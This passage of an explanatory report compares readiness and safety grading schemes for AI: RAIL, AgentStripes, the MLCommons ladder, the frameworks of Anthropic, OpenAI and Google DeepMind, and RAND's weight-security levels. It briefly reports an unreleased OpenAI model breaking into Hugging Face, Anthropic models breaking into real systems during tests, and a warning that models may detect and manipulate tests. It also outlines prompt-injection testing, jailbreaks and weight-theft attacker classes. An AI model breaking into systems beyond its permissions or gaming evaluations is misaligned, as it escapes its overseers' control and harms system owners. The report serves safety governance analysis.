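recommended level = min(provisional level, six caps, regulatory limit)

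The regulatory limit is 7 if the application is in a regulated field and its description doesn't mention certification, and 9 otherwise. A last prompt has the language model review the whole file and propose a level. The program takes the lower of this proposal and the recommendation, so this review can lower the result but never raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tested this on ten master's and doctoral theses in robotics and computer vision. One thesis, on detecting tomatoes, had results on real images, so its provisional level was 5. The prompt responsible for data quality found a sentence in which the author admitted that the classes in the real validation set were unbalanced, and it returned a cap of 4. The other five dimensions returned 9, and so did the regulatory rule:

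min(5, 9, 9, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9) = 4

Unbalanced validation data can make a poor model look good. If 95 of 100 test images show ripe fruit, a model that labels every image "ripe" is 95% accurate but misses the other five. When Vasquez and colleagues gave the same language model all the rules in a single prompt, it missed the sentence and left the thesis at level 5.

They compared four configurations on the same ten theses, all using the language model Qwen3-32B.

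| Rules | How the program applied them | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL | Single prompt | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| TRL as adapted to AI by Martínez-Plumed and co-authors | Single prompt | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | Single prompt | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Unified AI Readiness Level | RAIL | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

The two configurations gave the same level to only three of the ten theses. Both means were 4.7 because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. One thesis, about a model available through a cloud service, got a 6 under the original TRL, a 7 under the adapted version and a 4 under both versions of the new scale. Changing the grading rules can evidently change a level considerably, even when the text and the language model stay the same.

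The comparison can't show which rulebook is right, because no expert rated the theses. Vasquez and colleagues argue that the adapted TRL is too generous, since it put six of the ten theses at level 7, and student projects rarely get as far as an operational prototype. One thesis supports their argument, because it got a 7 for reconstructing a single object with a real camera in a laboratory, which is not an operational environment. This makes the 7s doubtful, but it doesn't confirm the 4s and 5s. RAIL takes minimums at two stages, so it was likely to give lower levels than a single prompt whether or not they were correct.

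The missed sentence about unbalanced data is better evidence for RAIL than RAIL's mean, because anyone can check that the sentence is in the thesis. RAIL and the single prompt agreed on eight of the ten theses, so only the other two can justify the extra work. RAIL also takes about six times as long per thesis. Vasquez and colleagues ran each configuration once with a fixed random seed, so they don't know how often RAIL would assign the same levels again. They plan to collect levels from experts at several institutions, which would let them measure the program's accuracy and how much the experts agree with each other.

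### How AgentStripes separates a rating from its evidence

AgentStripes, which Naik and colleagues published in October 2026, grades one released version of an AI agent. It checks 40 capabilities, such as preventing a run from continuing without limit and keeping passwords and keys secret. It rates each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and separately grades the evidence for that rating. This evidence credit is 0.50 for documentation, usually 0.70 for code, 0.85 for the developer's own runs, 0.95 for a published test suite that anyone can rerun, and 1.00 for tests in the assessor's own sandbox or by an independent party.

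The two grades combine by multiplication:

capability credit = (rating / 3) × evidence credit

A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation (3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50) still earns slightly more than an adequate one that the assessor can see in the code (2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47). The credits then go into a weighted average out of 100, in which a capability whose failure could do serious harm counts three times as much as a minor one. Every 12.5 points earns one "stripe", up to seven.

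Gates can hold an agent below the level that its score would earn.

| Stripes | Name | Score needed | What the gates require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not demonstrated | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Assessable | 12.5 | A stated purpose, working instructions for running the agent, clear tool descriptions and no exposed secrets |
| 2 | Safeguarded as built | 25 | Adequate safeguards in the release as shipped |
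| 3 | Demonstrated | 37.5 | Developer's runs that show every safety behaviour |
| 4 | Demonstrated, broad | 50 | As for 3 |
| 5 | Reproducible | 62.5 | Public repeatable tests, or the assessor's own, that show every safety behaviour |
| 6 | Reproducible, broad | 75 | As for 5 |
| 7 | Independently tested | 87.5 | Tests by a party independent of both developer and assessor |

The safety behaviours are keeping runs within a limit, reporting failures, and treating outside text as information, not instructions. Where relevant, they also include controls on actions with serious consequences and isolation of any code the agent writes. For example, to show that outside text can't be used to take over the agent, someone must try at least 20 attacks the developer hasn't seen, five times each, and none may trigger an action with serious consequences. An agent that scores 51 has enough points for four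 stripes but gets only two if nobody has run such tests.

AgentStripes treats missing information much more strictly than RAIL does. A capability that the assessor can't see does not raise the level. If the assessor could not check a requirement, the result is a range, such as "0 to 1 stripes", and Naik and colleagues call that level undetermined.

### What changed the AgentStripes levels

Naik and colleagues tried the scale on 30 public code repositories, with three language-model judges for each. The judges read code and documentation but did not run the agents, so the gates capped every result at two stripes. Seventeen agents received one stripe, one received two, and the level of the remaining 12 was undetermined.

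The 12 levels were undetermined because the judges' dossiers had too little space. Each dossier was limited to 90,000 characters and typically held 11 files from an agent folder of more than 130. Whenever judges left a capability required by a gate unrated, the material they wanted was in the repository but not in the dossier. For one agent, they could read a claim that it ran code in a sandbox, but they could not see the code that was supposed to do it. These undetermined levels therefore reflect the limits of the assessment, and we can learn little about the agents from them.

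A second panel of judges then read the same dossiers and assigned the same level in 27 of 30 cases. Kappa was 0.79, just inside the band that *An Architecture Process Maturity Model of Software Product Line Engineering* (2015) calls excellent agreement for software assessments. Another comparison covered 22 repositories, and an earlier version of the software had chosen different files for most of the dossiers. Only 11 of the 22 levels stayed the same, and kappa was 0.09. Panels assigning levels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 10.

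The judges in that comparison were also new, but this probably explains little of the drop. When two panels judged the same dossiers for eight of the repositories, they agreed on all eight levels. Naik and colleagues also rebuilt the dossiers of nine repositories so that files with names suggesting a safeguard came first. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings but no final levels. By comparison, 6 of 54 safety ratings changed when two panels read the same dossier.

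The individual ratings agreed fairly well even when the dossiers differed. Where both panels rated a capability, they gave it the same rating 84% of the time. The levels differed because some capabilities could be rated by only one panel. Most agreement statistics leave out missing ratings, but a single missing rating can leave a gate undecided and lower the whole level. Measuring only the agreement between ratings would therefore have made the levels look reliable too.

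The same problem probably affects human panels. In a gated review under MLTRL, the team chooses what to present, so two equally careful boards could assign different levels if they saw different test reports. A fixed list of required documents might fix this, though better training for reviewers would not. NASA's table of evidence is a short version of such a list.

The AgentStripes figures probably overstate how well independent assessors would agree. All the judges were Claude models, which are likely to make similar mistakes, and no human rated the repositories. Even within one panel, ratings were unreliable for two of the capabilities that decide the safety gate, namely whether the agent reports its failures and whether it separates outside text from instructions.

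The levels also depend on choices that Naik and colleagues made. Moderate changes to the credits and weights altered at most one of the 30 levels, but relaxing the safety gate by one point on the rating scale changed 13. They revised the rules after seeing results from the same repositories, and under the earlier rules four agents, instead of one, would have had two stripes. A fair test needs repositories that weren't used to write the rules, and Naik and colleagues list this among their next steps.

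### Levels from benchmark results

A scale can also avoid much of the assessors' judgement by basing its levels on test scores. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) grades an agent separately for each task, such as booking flights. The ladder comes from MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, and is meant to inform decisions about adopting agents and to direct testing effort where it will be most useful.

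The ladder starts at R0, where research benchmarks suggest that an agent may be able to do the task. At R1, a purpose-built benchmark confirms that it can. At R2, it stays within its task. R3 has three parts: protecting confidential data, remaining under the user's control and coping with unusual situations. R4 covers resistance to attack and misuse, and R5 covers the remaining requirements, including predictability. To save effort, MLCommons builds the benchmark for a level only after an agent has reached the previous level.

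By December 2025 no task had reached R1. Agents for flight booking, retail orders and telephone support did not do well enough on the research benchmarks, though the task of running a vending machine might have been ready. For the first three tasks, McGregor and colleagues looked at whether an agent could succeed four times in a row. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would do this only about 41% of the time if its attempts were independent. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these findings describe only late 2025.

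People still have to judge when research results are good enough to justify building the R1 benchmark. McGregor and colleagues also warn that research benchmarks can be trusted to show that a system lacks an ability, but not that it has one. An agent that fails an easy booking benchmark can't book flights reliably, but one that passes may have exploited some quirk of the benchmark.

The reliability of benchmark scores depends on the conclusion drawn from them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how consistently tests would rank models across varied agent tasks. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when they came from nine. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't always help. Changing the software that connects a model to its tools can also alter the conclusion, so a level based on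 benchmarks applies to the complete product tested, not to the model alone.

The 0.75 figure doesn't apply to the MLCommons ladder, because the ladder assesses one task at a time. A score averaged over nine kinds of work doesn't help someone buying a booking agent, who mainly needs to know whether a second set of booking tasks would give the same result.

### Does a higher level predict fewer failures?

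None of these studies tests whether AI systems at higher levels fail less often after release. Naik and colleagues say that nobody can yet claim that more stripes mean fewer failures. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* offers "reproducible qualification decisions across teams" but reports no trial of them and does not specify how to set the thresholds.

The closest result for AI agents is for CLEAR, a composite score that covers cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability. According to Naik and colleagues, CLEAR had a correlation of 0.83 with how ready 15 deployment managers thought the agents were, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This shows that the score captures something managers care about, but their opinions are predictions, and the study did not check them against what the agents later did.

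Outside AI, some evidence links higher TRLs to better project outcomes. *SMART* (2022), which adapts readiness assessment to EU rules on network security, cites the GAO's 1999 finding that projects more often succeeded in integrating technologies with higher TRLs. Among 62 defence programmes cited by Olechowski and colleagues, mature technologies arrived closer to schedule and budget. These findings are good reasons to take TRLs seriously when planning a project, but they mostly concern physical technology, and a system delivered on time can still make harmful mistakes.

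Random disagreement between assessors makes a link between readiness and failures harder to find, because it weakens the observed correlation roughly in proportion to the square root of the scores' reliability. If the true correlation were 0.5, scores as unreliable as those of the two medical experts would show a correlation of about 0.5 × √0.30 = 0.27. A small study could easily miss a correlation that weak, leading researchers to conclude that readiness made no difference. A narrow range of levels also makes a link harder to find. Seventeen of the 18 definite AgentStripes levels were the same, so they could hardly distinguish the agents that will fail from those that won't.

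Naik and colleagues have proposed a study that would measure reliability and validity separately. At least two human experts and language models from at least two companies would rate each agent, using rules fixed in advance. Other people, who didn't know the levels, would then inject faults into the agents' tools and networks and carry out authorized attacks on the agents. The researchers would look for a correlation of at least 0.3 between higher scores and fewer failures. They would also check whether agents held back by the safety gate broke the rules at least 10 percentage points more often than agents with similar scores that had passed it. If they didn't, the researchers would have to reconsider the gate's threshold, which for now they have set by their own judgement.

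## What do developers' AI safety levels and capability tiers grade?

The largest AI developers also use levels to decide how closely to guard their own most capable models. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels (ASLs), OpenAI has tiers called High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Such levels can grade the hazard, meaning the harm a model could help someone do, or the safeguards meant to prevent it. Anthropic modelled its levels on laboratory biosafety, which grades hazard and safeguards on separate scales.

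### Biosafety levels and risk groups

A biosafety level (BSL) grades a laboratory's containment, which includes its working practices, safety equipment and building. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a joint manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes four levels. The NIH also sorts organisms into four risk groups, according to how serious a disease each one causes in healthy adults and whether doctors can prevent or treat it.

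| Number | Risk group (the organism) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not associated with disease in healthy adults | Open benches, handwashing and basic precautions |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious and often treatable | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that may create splashes or spray |
| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease that may be treatable | All work with the organism inside cabinets or similar equipment; air flows into the room, not out |
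| 4 | Causes serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment | An isolated zone, with sealed cabinets or full-body suits that have their own air supply |

An organism's risk group is a good first guess at the biosafety level (BSL) required to handle it, but the level also depends on what a laboratory does with it. HIV is in Risk Group 3, yet hospital laboratories test patients' blood for it at BSL-2. Producing the virus in large volumes or concentrating it requires BSL-3.

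A laboratory also keeps its biosafety level when it stores no pathogens. BSL-3 means that a room is fit for work on tuberculosis, but the label doesn't show whether the bacteria are present.

### How Anthropic changed the meaning of "ASL"

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. At first, the levels applied to both models and safeguards. An "ASL-3 model" was one that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and "ASL-3" was also the name for the measures that such a model required.

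Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times. The changelog in version 3.4 (2026) records how the term changed. This version took effect in July and was still in force in November.

| Version | Date | What "ASL" refers to | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Models and their safeguards | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Groups of safeguards | Capability thresholds determine when Anthropic needs stronger safeguards |
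| 2.1 | March 2025 | Groups of safeguards | Anthropic no longer has to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Groups of safeguards | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Safeguards already in place | Arguments for safety replace fixed lists for future models |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Safeguards already in place | New wording for some thresholds; changes to outside review |

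The October 2024 version separated capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities, from ASLs, which describe the protections those abilities call for. This separation suits models whose abilities develop unevenly. A model might know enough biology to help a novice make a weapon but still be unable to do an AI researcher's job, so a single grade for the whole model would be misleading.

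In the same version, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which it thought could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. Its staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The drawback is that outsiders can compare a test result with a published pass mark much more easily than they can judge an argument.

By then Anthropic had missed some of its own requirements. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year and judges that all posed minimal risk. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The new version extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped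 the fixed margin, so at least two of the four lapses would no longer have broken the rules.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is plausible, but under the promise, Anthropic had to decide what would count as too dangerous before it had such a model to sell.

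Version 3.0 removed the higher levels. "ASL" now refers only to protections that Anthropic already maintains, so ASL-3 still exists but no model can trigger an ASL-4. For future models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about risk instead of following a list of controls. One threshold is a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Its developer should argue that using or stealing the model would not make even a well-funded team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

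### What ASL-3 requires, and why Anthropic activated it

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, meant to stop people misusing a model through Anthropic's products, and a security standard, meant to stop people stealing the model's weights.

Anthropic's plan for the deployment standard, published in October 2024, had four layers:

- Access controls adapt the safeguards to the user, so a vetted research group may get looser filters than the public.
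- Classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise dangerous content, check requests and answers in real time.
- Slower and more thorough monitoring examines conversations afterwards.
- Staff respond quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak, which is a way of getting round the safeguards.

Version 3.4 keeps the same general approach and commits Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as its first ones.

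The security plan covers who can access the weights, what software can run on employees' machines and how the company would detect an intruder. For example, employees get only temporary access to the weights, and a colleague must approve it. The standard is not meant to stop the most capable state attackers.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights by one of the few employees capable of it. Anthropic may be right about the likelihood, but it can't recall stolen weights the way it can repair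 a classifier after a jailbreak.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model under ASL-3. Its system card reports a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had.

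In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the evidence on risk as still in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But these results aren't strong evidence of high risk either, because passing the tests doesn't show that a model could help someone succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

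If a model runs under ASL-3, an outsider can conclude that Anthropic could not show the model was safely below the capability threshold, but not that the model was above it. The ASL-3 deployment standard deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons, so the label gives little information about how well Anthropic prevents people from using the model to break into computers.

### How far the biosafety analogy holds

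Public bodies define biosafety levels. A university's biosafety committee may decide which level an experiment needs, but it can't change what that level requires. Anthropic writes the definitions of its own AI safety levels, applies them to itself and can change them. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy make the final decision on each risk assessment, and its board must approve changes to the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to require an outside review of a risk assessment.

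Biologists usually know an organism's hazards, such as how tuberculosis spreads, before they choose how to contain it. New organisms are an exception. In early 2020, laboratories had to choose precautions for the virus that causes Covid-19 while its dangers were still uncertain. AI developers are normally in this position, because they learn what a model can do by testing it during or after training, when employees may already be using it.

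Laboratory containment is also easier to inspect than a model's safeguards. An engineer can measure whether air flows into a room and whether a filter traps particles, but a model's safeguards have to withstand people looking for new ways past them. Red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, can show that a classifier fails, but they can't show that nobody will ever defeat it. For this reason, Anthropic offers no guarantee. It also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

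The number of levels is partly a convention in both biosafety and AI safety. Biosafety levels reflect some real differences, such as whether an organism spreads through the air, but the World Health Organization moved away from fixed levels in the 2020 edition of its laboratory manual. The manual asks laboratories to assess each procedure and add precautions to a common core. Anthropic made a similar change in 2026 when it moved from lists to arguments. The better objection to that change is that nobody outside the company has to approve those arguments, not just that it gave up fixed levels. By contrast, US laboratories that work with the most dangerous organisms must register with the government and pass inspections, however they assess their risks.

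### Tiers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades the hazard from three "Tracked Categories" of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats an ability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one rated Critical could open new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

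OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. In one, the model finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develops working attacks on them without human help. In the other, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

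In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out this level of ability in Astra, then an upcoming model. It had rated its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In response, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its use as an agent. As with ASL-3 in 2025, the developer acted because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, without having established that the model had it.

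The safeguards attached to a tier are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as "sufficiently minimiz[ing]" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, outsiders can learn more from a High rating about a model's abilities than about its safeguards.

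In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also increased its monitoring, which requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This added computing makes the worry about less careful competitors easier to understand.

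In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still writing a framework to make this a rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research to staff use to public release. So OpenAI is moving towards written arguments too, though it has kept its capability tiers.

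Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version (September 2025), also grades hazard. A Critical Capability Level is an ability that, without safeguards, could create a heightened risk of severe harm. The framework defines such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. For each level, the company recommends a degree of protection for the model's weights, using a scale from RAND, a US research institute. It also reviews a safety case for the model's release. Most domains have only one level, so it works more as a threshold than as a stage in a series.

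| Label | What receives it | What it grades | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL, since February 2026 | A set of safeguards in use | Safeguards | Anthropic maintains protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | A model or, for automated research, possibly the company's rate of progress | Hazard | Anthropic carries out its own plan and recommends more for the whole industry |
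| OpenAI's High and Critical | A model, in one category | Hazard | Safeguards before release; for Critical, during development too |
| Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels | A model, in one domain | Hazard | Recommended protection for the weights and a review of safeguards |

These labels can't be compared directly, because one company's High rating describes a danger and another's ASL-3 label describes a protection. A customer can't tell from them which model is more dangerous or which is better guarded.

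The developers also grade different hazards. Cyberattacks were never a formal category in Anthropic's policy, and version 3.0 removed the remaining references to them without explanation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. That judgement seemed more doubtful by August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra and Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

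### The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. The old policy had also planned to protect the weights of later models against state-level attackers, and Version 3.0 made this a recommendation to the industry.

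Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, though the views are their own. They think the policy change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic now publicly reports that the risk is too high but defends the release anyway.

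Anthropic replies that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and that one company can't control the risk. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says a single company may be unable to meet the highest security standards. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

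The complaint about rigid lists doesn't justify dropping the promise, because Anthropic could have replaced the lists with arguments and still promised to stop whenever it couldn't make a convincing one. The decision therefore depends on the claim about competition. Anthropic acknowledges that no careful developer has yet paused and been overtaken by reckless ones, but it considers this likely enough to prepare for.

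The old promise was also weaker than it appeared. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic now starts from more modest safeguards than it did under those versions, and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

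The earlier policy also gave Anthropic a reason to interpret doubtful evidence as showing that its models had not crossed a threshold. Anthropic made that judgement itself, and a positive answer could have led to expensive safeguards or a pause. The engineers who overrate the readiness of technologies they favour have a similar bias. The policy change should make Anthropic more willing to give a positive answer, but it does so by reducing the consequences of that answer.

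Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in some circumstances, all involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

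Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models. Anthropic and one competitor have good safeguards in some areas, and the third company has almost none. Because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful, neither rule requires it to wait. Yet the public might most want a pause in this kind of race, where pausing would also hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic remains free to pause, as version 3.1 made clear, but it has not promised to.

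Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive after studying the details. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and disclose more. They favor the third because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises nobody will keep. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

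In place of the earlier promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that only its staff use. In each report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. Williams and Freund value both, but point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure.

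### The automated-research threshold in November 2026

The new policy faced its first major test within nine months, over the threshold for automating AI research. A company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, or looks set to double, for reasons that plausibly include automation.

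Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold improvement. A company at the threshold would therefore achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year, rather than an 18-fold one. It would also need more than twice the research effort if extra effort brought diminishing returns.

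Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. The July revision dealt with a difficult case, in which progress from other sources slows but AI tools make up the difference, so the overall pace stays the same. Progress might then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall trend isn't accelerating. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

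In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

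The difference between 1.97 and 2 is probably much smaller than the uncertainty in either organisation's estimate, so careful assessors using the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Their verdict matters more than it would if safeguards increased gradually with the estimate, because some duties under this policy begin only at the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's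 research.

This makes it unclear which of Anthropic's duties now apply. The policy's rules on delay apply to a "highly capable" model that the company has built or is about to build. A company could meet the threshold because of its rate of progress without having built such a model or being about to build one. The filing does not specify which future models it refers to or when Anthropic expects them, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

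Outsiders can't check the determination and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster, which is a serious reason for secrecy.

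At this threshold, Anthropic's own plan is to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models and safeguards more systematically. It would also report on this work, with review by at least one outside expert. The plan does not include a pause. According to Williams and Freund, the threshold began as the higher of two research thresholds in the 2025 policy. That policy would have required Anthropic to have protection against state-level theft at this point, stop, or invoke its exception.

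Anthropic slowed down in November, although the policy did not clearly require it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

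The delay is evidence that a developer may hold back without a binding promise. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can change it, and 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would set speed limits of this kind and require risk assessments and outside testing. Under such a law, developers would no longer decide alone what happens when their models reach a threshold.

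## What do security levels for model weights grade?

Security levels for model weights grade how strong an attacker the protection should be able to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels, SL1 to SL5, and Google DeepMind states its recommendations for protecting weights on this scale. Developers' policies also cover weight protection because a developer's filters and monitoring are useless against someone who has stolen a copy of the model.

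### Why steal the weights?

Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power and data and years of research, and the weights contain the results. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that using a trained model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations are arranged, but might work that out from the weights. After that, the thief could use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

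Weights are also easier to defend than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but not its weights, which can take up terabytes. Most employees who use a model also never need to read the weights file. The scale doesn't apply to open-weight models, because protecting the developer's own copies achieves nothing once the weights are public.

### How RAND built the scale

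RAND first divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
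| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

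Insiders have far less money than the criminal groups in OC3, but they start with access. RAND put them in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

RAND then listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' products and breaking into buildings. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. For a few advanced methods used by states, RAND relied on testimony from several experts because there was no public evidence.

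Next, experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND asked them to assume that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND combined their views by judgement instead of calculating a mean. As an example, RAND (2024) wrote in its announcement of the report that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software a model runs on, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

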